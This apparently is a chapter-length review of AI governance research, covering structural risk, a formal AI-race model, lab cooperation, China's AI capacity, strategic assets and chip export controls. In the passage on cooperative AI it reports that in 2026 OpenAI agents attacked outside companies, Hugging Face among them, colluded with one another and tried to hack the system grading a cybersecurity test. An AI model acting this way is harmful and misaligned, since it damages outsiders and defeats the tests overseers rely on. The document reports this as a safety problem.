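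Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structural* risk, which a change in any one person's behaviour would do little to reduce. Their main example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. They compared this to a well-known, though disputed, account of 1914, in which railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

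Structures also affect how people build AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit. More engineers might have helped, but different incentives would have helped too.

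The Uber case shows why incentives matter, but it gives little support for treating structural risk as a separate category, because the crash was plainly also an accident. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah suggested that people say "accident" when they can blame somebody, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, and "structural" when no one in particular was at fault. The Uber crash was not structural by that test. It is probably better to ask how much malice, incompetence and bad incentives each contributed to a disaster.

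On the structural view, the problem lies in how competitors affect one another, so a company or country acting alone can do little about it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists, and wanted governments to begin work on shared rules while relations were still fairly calm.

### How research might affect outcomes

Dafoe returned to the purpose of the work in a 2020 essay on the field's "theory of impact". By then he put less weight on the scenario of a single superintelligent agent, and he also considered two others: many interacting AI systems, and AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. He argued that people who expect one superintelligence soon should concentrate on the few laboratories that might build it. Those who expect something more like electricity should spread their efforts across economics, law and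 military affairs, because the danger could come from many directions. Dafoe did not know which scenario was right, so he recommended a wide range of expertise. GovAI repeated this recommendation in its report for 2020 and acknowledged that its own work covered only a small fraction of the problem.

Dafoe described the influence of research in two stages. Researchers first produce assets, which later help someone such as a chief executive, a general or a diplomat make a better decision. These assets include the written findings, the researchers' competence, reputation and contacts, and the younger people they train. Dafoe guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the findings. He thought most people should still concentrate on producing good research, because that is how they acquire the other assets.

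Dafoe's main evidence was the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his account helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that they would need global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that no one could have foreseen, such as spying, quarrels over Eastern Europe, and the character of the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch. Dafoe concluded that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written years ahead, was almost certain to fail, and that it would be more useful to have experts ready whom decision-makers already trusted.

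This is a sensible reading of the nuclear case, although the negotiations failed even with experts of Robert Oppenheimer's standing involved. The theory is also convenient for a research group, because if a paper changes no policy, its author can still say that writing it trained people. The figure of 80 per cent is not based on data. The best test would be where GovAI's researchers went and what they did there. Dafoe's own job at DeepMind put him much closer to important decisions, which fits the theory, but a company may hire an able academic for many reasons.

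### The agenda and the AI policy of 2025 and 2026

Dafoe openly left out moderate and small risks and said relatively little about opportunities. He was writing for people who gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in the effective altruism movement, and he thought markets were less likely to deal with risks than to pursue benefits. He did not claim that catastrophe was probable, or even that extreme risks were the most important ones. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a machine-learning audience, he called it a common misunderstanding that anyone who pays attention to a risk must think it likely.

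In the agenda, Dafoe mentioned that Google's software had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, but only to show that a quick repair does not solve a general problem. He declined to rank his questions. According to *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, the field still lacked clarity about its different research programmes.

Laws now address several of the subjects the agenda raised. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure the computing power behind AI systems. Since August 2025, the European Union has imposed extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Dafoe also listed whistleblower protection among the arrangements that might be needed. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic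 dangers, and requires the companies to publish their safety plans.

Dafoe was also right to worry about the language of races. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", and that July the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. Dafoe's laboratory scenario has also become less hypothetical. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which was 29 months away, compared with 24 months in Dafoe's scenario.

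His guesses about the order of events were less accurate. He expected that AI advisers that could help ordinary citizens with politics would need something close to general intelligence and so would come relatively late. Chatbots that could discuss almost any political question reached the public in 2022, well before AI could do most of the strategic tasks on his list. Governments then had to regulate one product with thousands of uses. European officials had not expected this either, and had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft law organised around particular uses.

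In hindsight, Dafoe also expected too much from international cooperation and paid too little attention to domestic law. He spent one paragraph on public opinion and regulation and about seven pages on international security. He thought an international agency to set safety standards was feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing", and he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative compared with those between rivals in past arms races. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. By December 2026 several countries had national institutes that test AI models, but no international agency could set binding safety standards for them.

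Among the things that might suddenly speed up AI, Dafoe listed the digitised textbooks and web pages "waiting to be read" by a system that could learn from them. This was one of his best predictions, since developers of language models later used such text. But he asked only about patents and trade secrets, not about who owned the writing, which was a large gap. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

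## A model of an AI race and the turn to cooperation

Dafoe asked in his agenda whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. FHI researchers had already found that it is, at least in a simple mathematical model, four years before the institute had an AI governance team. In the eight-page technical report *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how much safety rival AI developers would give up to finish first. The journal *AI & Society* published the model under the same title in 2016.

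### How the race works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

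A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, the degree to which the team minds a rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

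They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

Suppose first that everyone's capability is public. Only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

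s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The second team would have to lower its safety level to 0.2 to overtake, and that would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try to overtake. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

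### Why more information can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. They thought the last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but had little idea how hard the problem was.

A team that knows nothing can judge a small cut in safety, ε, only by its average effect. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those the cut only adds a risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so every team chooses that level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

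The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

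The researchers were surprised to find that, in this model, disaster is never more likely when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know their own or everyone's. A team that cannot tell how close its rivals are gains little, on average, from a small cut in safety. When capabilities are public, a leader with a rival just behind it knows that it must cut safety a great deal to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues called this an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. But public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

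The paper's practical advice was mostly about reducing the number of teams and the enmity between them. Teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and funders could favour technical approaches where teams gain little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to control information, and they warned that secrecy could undermine the trust that agreements need. Bostrom later revisited openness as a possible cause of racing.

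### The assumptions and the models that changed them

The gloomy results depend on a single prize, which goes entirely to the first team to finish. The other teams care about the outcome only because of their enmity toward the winner and the risk of disaster. Taking more care always slows a team down and never helps it attract customers or staff. Each team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, chooses only once, and cannot make a binding promise. Armstrong and colleagues suggested some refinements, such as letting enmity vary between teams and having the race unfold over time.

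Other researchers soon modeled the race over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), each team chooses at every step between a safe method, which is slower and costs more, and an unsafe one, which puts the team that uses it at risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) kept the repeated choice and made a setback more likely the more often the winner had skipped precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used the 2013 model with public capabilities and added a promise by the winner to share its gains.

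A larger lead always helps in the 2013 model, but not in the one by Stafford and Trager (2022). They considered a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The laggard can enforce the deal by threatening to start racing again. When the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader far in front may therefore be safer if it wins, as in the 2013 model, but harder to bring into an agreement.

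The finding about information changes most when developers can react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but hold back out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either behaviour can sustain itself, and even very fast safety research does not rule out racing.

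Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new capabilities until they release a product. That made restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that broke the truce could build a bigger lead before its rival noticed. This is compatible with the 2013 result because the teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information about their rivals only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that choose repeatedly can use it to catch cheating and respond. AI companies now release new models every few months, so their situation is much closer to repeated choice, and the 2013 paper gives them little excuse for secrecy.

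There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves increased the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held.

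In a further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The pattern fits the idea that a close rival makes people careless, but it needs a fresh test because the researchers looked for it after their main predictions had failed. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

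### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, objected to describing AI development as a race. They assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, such as an incentive to cut corners. Their paper shared the best-paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the FHI model well, and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for discussing it with them.

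The formula for the leader's safety helps make the objection precise. Politicians raise enmity when they describe a rival as an enemy, and executives shrink the perceived lead when they announce that the rival has nearly caught up. Either would lower the leader's safety, even if the technology had not changed.

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country cannot treat the other side's speed as fixed when it chooses its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the FHI model, adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes proper public debate about the risks harder.

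Some companies have also had commercial reasons to talk this way. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article drawing on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, large technology firms promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Andreessen used it to argue against safety regulation. This is good evidence that the idea was useful to them, but weaker evidence that it made anyone build AI faster.

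One objection is that developers would compete even if nobody called it a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agreed, writing that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers. People also need to describe competitive pressure before they can agree to reduce it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The signatories described the same pressure as people who want to win the race but drew the opposite conclusion, which suggests that what people recommend doing about a race matters more than whether they use the word.

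### Cooperation between laboratories

The 2013 paper recommended agreements between teams but did not model any. In 2019 Amanda Askell and colleagues addressed this gap without equations, treating safety as a collective-action problem. AI companies might all prefer a careful industry, yet each might cut corners if it expected the others to.

*Coordinated pausing*, a later GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a more concrete plan. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would hear about the result and pause related work too. Everyone would resume once adequate precautions were in place. In the race model, a team that stops alone gives up its lead, so a coordinated pause has an advantage over a lone one. But the plan gives a company a reason not to look too hard for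 dangerous capabilities, so it would work best if someone else ran the tests.

### Cooperative AI

Dafoe also tried to interest machine-learning researchers in cooperation as a technical subject. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) for a workshop that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind. The paper defined Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines "find ways to improve their joint welfare".

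This is a different aim from making a single system do what its owner wants. Two self-driving cars could each serve their passengers faithfully and still block each other at a junction. Dafoe and colleagues used driving to illustrate four abilities that cooperation needs:

- **Understanding.** A car has to judge what others want and believe, for example whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
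- **Communication.** A car waiting in a narrow car park needs some way to show the drivers behind it that another car is about to pull out.
- **Commitment.** A driver waiting for a parking space might let others pass, but only if they could credibly promise not to take it.
- **Institutions.** Drivers as a group might be better off with rules that no single car can create, such as a well-designed congestion charge.

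Governments preparing for a pandemic need the same abilities. They may hide an outbreak, and in a crisis they face great pressure to break a promise to share supplies. Dafoe and colleagues expected much of the technical research to deal with agents whose interests coincide, like players on one team. They wanted more work on mixed motives, where agents have some reason to cooperate and some reason to deceive each other. AI laboratories in a race have mixed motives too, but the paper is about AI systems and the tools people could build with them, and it offers no plan for the laboratories.

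The paper acknowledges that better cooperation can do harm. A group that works well together can shut others out, as sellers do when they collude to raise prices. A system that learns to cooperate may also learn to coerce, because some of the skills are similar. For example, a method for making promises believable can also make threats believable.

Research on the subject grew after 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a philanthropic funder. In 2025 it published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, in which Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

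By 2026, cooperation among AI agents had become a practical safety problem. That summer, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, described the agents in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. He also reported milder incidents at his own company. The agents cooperated very well, but at the expense of outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues had been right to list this kind of danger, and more skill at cooperating would not have prevented it.

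### How leading developers have behaved

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The clause is still close to what the 2013 model predicts, because it makes one company's precautions depend on a rival's.

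The events of 2026 fit the model less well. In the model nothing goes wrong until the race is over, but real developers have accidents during the race and can learn from them. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They gave up little by agreeing, and David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the appeal would look like an attempt to get favourable regulation.

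Amodei's limit on slowing down closely resembles the race formula. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China, because an unrestrained rival would otherwise pull ahead. In the model, when enmity is 1, the second team takes no precautions, so the leader can give up exactly its lead for safety. At any lower enmity, it can give up more. Amodei was in effect assuming the worst case. That may be prudent, but it leaves out the possibility of reducing enmity, which the 2013 paper presented as the most useful change people could make.

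He also rejects the assumption that safety is only a competitive disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which encourages those companies to copy it. He concedes that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into both the race to the top and the race to develop AI faster, and that the standards it aims for are still far too low. Such copying may well improve particular practices, but it gives no company a reason to accept a long delay that its rivals would not match.

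Longer delays would require companies to be able to check on one another. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. This follows the logic of Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities. Amodei added that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. At the end of September, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

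In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The simplest version of the race model would not predict this delay from a company with such close rivals.

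But the delay may have slowed the race very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thought this estimate slightly too low. He expected a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He estimated that if Anthropic kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

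## China's AI strategy and control of strategic technology

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. GovAI had made an early attempt to measure that lead. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), the Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding combined statistics with his own translations of Chinese policy documents to assess China's goals in AI and how well placed it was to achieve them. He testified on the subject in Washington the next year and also started ChinAI, a newsletter of Chinese writing about AI in English translation.

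### China's plan and four misconceptions

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some fields of AI by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set a target for the output of the "core" AI industry at each date, rising from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion yuan (about $151 billion) in 2030. A market-research firm expected that industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years.

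Two professors who had advised on the plan traced the urgency to March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They called the win a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Dafoe asked in his agenda what might serve as AI's Sputnik moment, and for China it may already have been AlphaGo's win.

Ding disputed four common beliefs about China's AI strategy. He argued that the country's push into AI began before the plan, since Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier and much of the plan reused methods from a 2006 science programme. He also argued that Beijing did not direct everything from the top. Ministries were competing for control of AI policy, 15 government offices ended up sharing the work, and private companies such as Baidu and Tencent led much of the innovation.

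The third belief was that nobody in China discussed the ethics or safety of AI. Ding cited a 2017 book by Tencent researchers and a government institute that called for "strong regulations". But he also found that Chinese researchers had little contact with Western ones. Of more than 150 people at a well-known 2017 conference on beneficial AI, only one worked at a Chinese institution. Chinese interest has since grown, at least as measured by the number of papers. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports 812 Chinese papers on responsible AI in 2025 and 394 American ones.

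The last belief was that China was winning an AI arms race, and Ding built his index to test it.

### The AI Potential Index

Ding divided AI development into four drivers. For each driver, he averaged one to three statistics that showed a country's share of the world total. A country's score is the average of its four results, so a country with all the world's AI capacity would score 100.

| Driver | Statistics used | China | United States |
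|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and talent | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Firms | AI companies; investment from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

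Qi Lu, then a senior executive at Baidu, had argued that China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses. Ding used the index to calculate that, for this to be true, data would have to matter more than four times as much as each other driver. His own figures imply a higher threshold, about 5.2 times, which makes Lu's claim even harder to defend. If data has weight w and the other drivers have weight 1, the countries are level when 48.5 + 20w = 124.6 + 5.5w.

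Ding called the index a first cut and told readers to trust the relative sizes more than the exact numbers. Some of the statistics were weak. The number of phone users is a poor guide to how useful a country's data is. Half of the hardware score was based on funding for two makers of reprogrammable chips in each country, although Ding wrote that graphics chips were the best for training AI. One source put China's share of world investment at 6.6 per cent and another put it at 33 per cent, but using the second source for both countries raises China's score only to about 19 and leaves the American score at 33.

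The decision to average matters much more. An average treats the drivers as substitutes, so plenty of data can make up for a lack of chips. In his agenda, Dafoe had considered the opposite case, in which progress equals the smallest input. On that rule, China would score 5.8 and the United States 5.5, practically a tie. That would have been a strange conclusion in 2018, but it shows how much the finding that China had "half" of America's capabilities depends on an assumption about how the drivers combine. Ding varied the drivers' weights but did not test that assumption.

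Ding's index also measured resources rather than results, so it did not support Axios' headline, *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*. A country with half the resources may still build models that are nearly as good, and Ding had noted that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world.

By March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese rival on Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers, according to CIW. A gap in time is easier to interpret than a gap in scores, and the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. The gap in private investment had grown. American AI firms raised six to seven times as much as Chinese ones in Ding's figures for 2012 to 2016, and 23 times as much in 2025, though China's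 state investment funds complicate the comparison. Ding was right that the United States led and that hardware was China's weak point, but his index was a poor guide to how close the models would become.

It also left out how widely people use AI. Ding later argued in the essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* that a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy deserves more attention than its ability to invent one, and that China was weak at spreading technology. China is not weak at this in every field, since it installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

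### What makes an asset strategic

Governments often call a technology "strategic" without saying what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a definition in the form of a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is the asset's economic or military value. *Externality* is the part of the asset's benefits or risks that falls on the rest of the country, which companies and military branches therefore ignore. *Nationalization* is how much one nation gains or loses from that externality relative to its rivals. Because the three terms are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to an army, but almost any country can make or buy them, so they need no attention from the head of government.

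Ding and Dafoe described three kinds of externality. An asset is *cumulative* if early leaders become hard to catch, as with aircraft engines. It is *infrastructure* if its benefits spread through the whole economy or military, as with railways. It creates *dependency* if it has few suppliers and few substitutes, so an enemy could cut it off.

Nitrates in the First World War show how the three terms work together. Germany needed them for explosives, so their importance was high. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply, and the externality was also high because a German firm buying from Chile had little reason to pay for protection against a risk that fell mainly on the nation. The harm was one-sided because the British navy could stop shipments to Germany without stopping Britain's own. Britain did impose a blockade, and Germany might have lost much sooner if it had not developed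 synthetic nitrogen, which reduced its dependence on Chilean nitrates and therefore their strategic value.

The definition is most useful for narrowing a list of strategic technologies. In 1986 the American government treated machine tools in general as strategic and persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports. The limits held back Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which were becoming suppliers of some of these tools and would have made America less dependent on Japan. Ding and Dafoe would have targeted only specialised tools that Japan dominated, such as grinders for ceramics. They conceded that such cases could not prove that better lists make a country stronger. Their formula also has no units, so two officials can accept it and still disagree about the value of every term.

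For AI, they considered infrastructure the most important of the three and thought that policymakers paid too much attention to dependency. Chipmaking machines show how the aims can conflict. American firms had about half the world market, so the US government could hurt China by blocking sales. But European and Japanese competitors might then win those sales and use the money and experience to overtake the American firms.

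### How control moves between states, firms and researchers

A government can act on such a judgment only if it has some control over the technology. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) studied how that control shifted in three earlier cases. In her model, the state pays for early research and researchers make most of the discoveries, then firms take over both roles as the technology matures. The state comes to depend on the firms' products and also uses the law to keep them away from rivals.

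Aerospace began as a military project. After the Cold War, private money replaced much of the state funding, and the Pentagon started leasing capacity on commercial satellites. Congress tightened export rules as it came to see China as a threat in space. Aerospace fitted the model least well, partly because the government remained an important customer.

Biotechnology grew out of publicly funded civilian research. Private investment surged after the court case *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* opened the way to more patents. Security became a central concern for the state much later, especially after the anthrax attacks of 2001, when new laws restricted some foreign researchers.

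The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to keep strong cryptographic methods secret, but academics developed their own. The agency pressed them not to publish, largely without success, and firms won looser export rules in the 1990s. By 2003 the NSA had approved a public encryption standard for classified information. Companies and the agency moved from cooperation to open conflict after Edward Snowden revealed its surveillance in 2013, although some companies quietly kept helping the government.

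Leung predicted that the American government would become more willing and able to control AI, using tools such as export controls, and that AI firms would face more pressure to serve national defence. She also expected researchers to lose the influence they seemed to have at the time. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google had let the contract lapse. Leung thought researchers' power came partly from a shortage of talent that might not last.

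Her forecast about export controls came true within about three years. It was not bold, since the Commerce Department had said in November 2018 that it was considering controls on AI. The cryptography case suggests that her model better predicts when a state will try to control a technology than whether it will succeed.

### The case against export controls

A month after the date on her thesis, Leung publicly argued against the export controls it had predicted. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) sets out three conditions for such controls to work. The countries imposing them must supply enough of the product that refusing to sell it makes it scarce, officials must be able to stop it from leaving, and the controls must not do too much damage to those countries' own industries.

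They thought most of AI failed these tests. The United States had a clear monopoly on only a few components. An algorithm can be carried on a thumb drive or sent over any internet connection, and encryption software had spread this way despite the controls on it. The government could try to restrict people instead, but more than half of the top AI talent working in America was foreign, and the largest group came from China. Sending those researchers home would strengthen America's competitors.

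Their main evidence on cost was weaker. They blamed a 1999 law on satellite exports for part of a fall in America's share of the world market for satellite components, from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. Most of those years came before the law, so it can explain little of the fall.

Leung and colleagues made an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to design and make AI chips, where a small number of democracies still led and could plausibly control exports. Even so, they called export controls a niche tool at best. They preferred better science education, easier visas, and cooperation with allies and, on safety, sometimes with China. They worried that shutting China out would increase hostility, which in FHI's race model makes developers less careful.

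### The chip controls since 2022

The American controls introduced in October 2022 fall mostly within that exception, since they cover advanced chips and the machines for making them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recounts how the Biden administration tried to go further in January 2025 by proposing controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. American policy has therefore mainly tested controls on hardware, where, according to the 2019 article, they were most likely to work, and has done little to test the claim that software is hard to control.

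Export controls have certainly leaked. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail, because of smuggling and because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware. Leung and colleagues had described Cold War controls as effective for at least some time, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies and that the current system is similarly porous.

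Controls can also encourage the development of substitutes, as the blockade did with nitrates. In 2015, the United States stopped Intel from selling certain powerful processors to China. The next year, a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors became the world's fastest. The ban may not have caused this, and China never sold those processors commercially.

Critics of the chip export controls often cite DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. But according to The Republic of Agora (2025), DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that the American chipmaker Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success suggests that the first rules were too narrow more than it suggests that a complete ban would fail. The shrinking gap between Chinese and American models is also ambiguous evidence, because nobody knows how small the gap would be without the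 controls.

The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies is that many got around them by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. They would have had less reason to do this if they could get enough good chips at home. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) had identified cloud computing as a loophole, but warned that closing it could harm AI research at American universities.

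An American rule on this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres are much easier to find than software, which helps enforcement. But customers can hide their identity, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that companies already evade controls through subsidiaries and intermediaries. It also warns that foreign suppliers can fill the gap when America's allies have looser rules, much as Leung and colleagues had feared.

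The release dates of Chinese models should give some idea of how much rented chips matter. If a Chinese developer lost access to chips rented overseas and then took twice as long to produce its next major model, chip controls would look like much more than a niche tool. If it kept to its old schedule, that would mean it had found chips elsewhere or had never needed the rented ones very much.

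## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

Criminals, terrorists and a country's own rulers can misuse AI, as can the rival governments that export controls target. In February 2017, FHI and two Cambridge research centres held a two-day workshop in Oxford on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. On the first day, specialists in AI, robotics and cybersecurity gave talks, and the guests then discussed possible attacks and defences in groups. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical.

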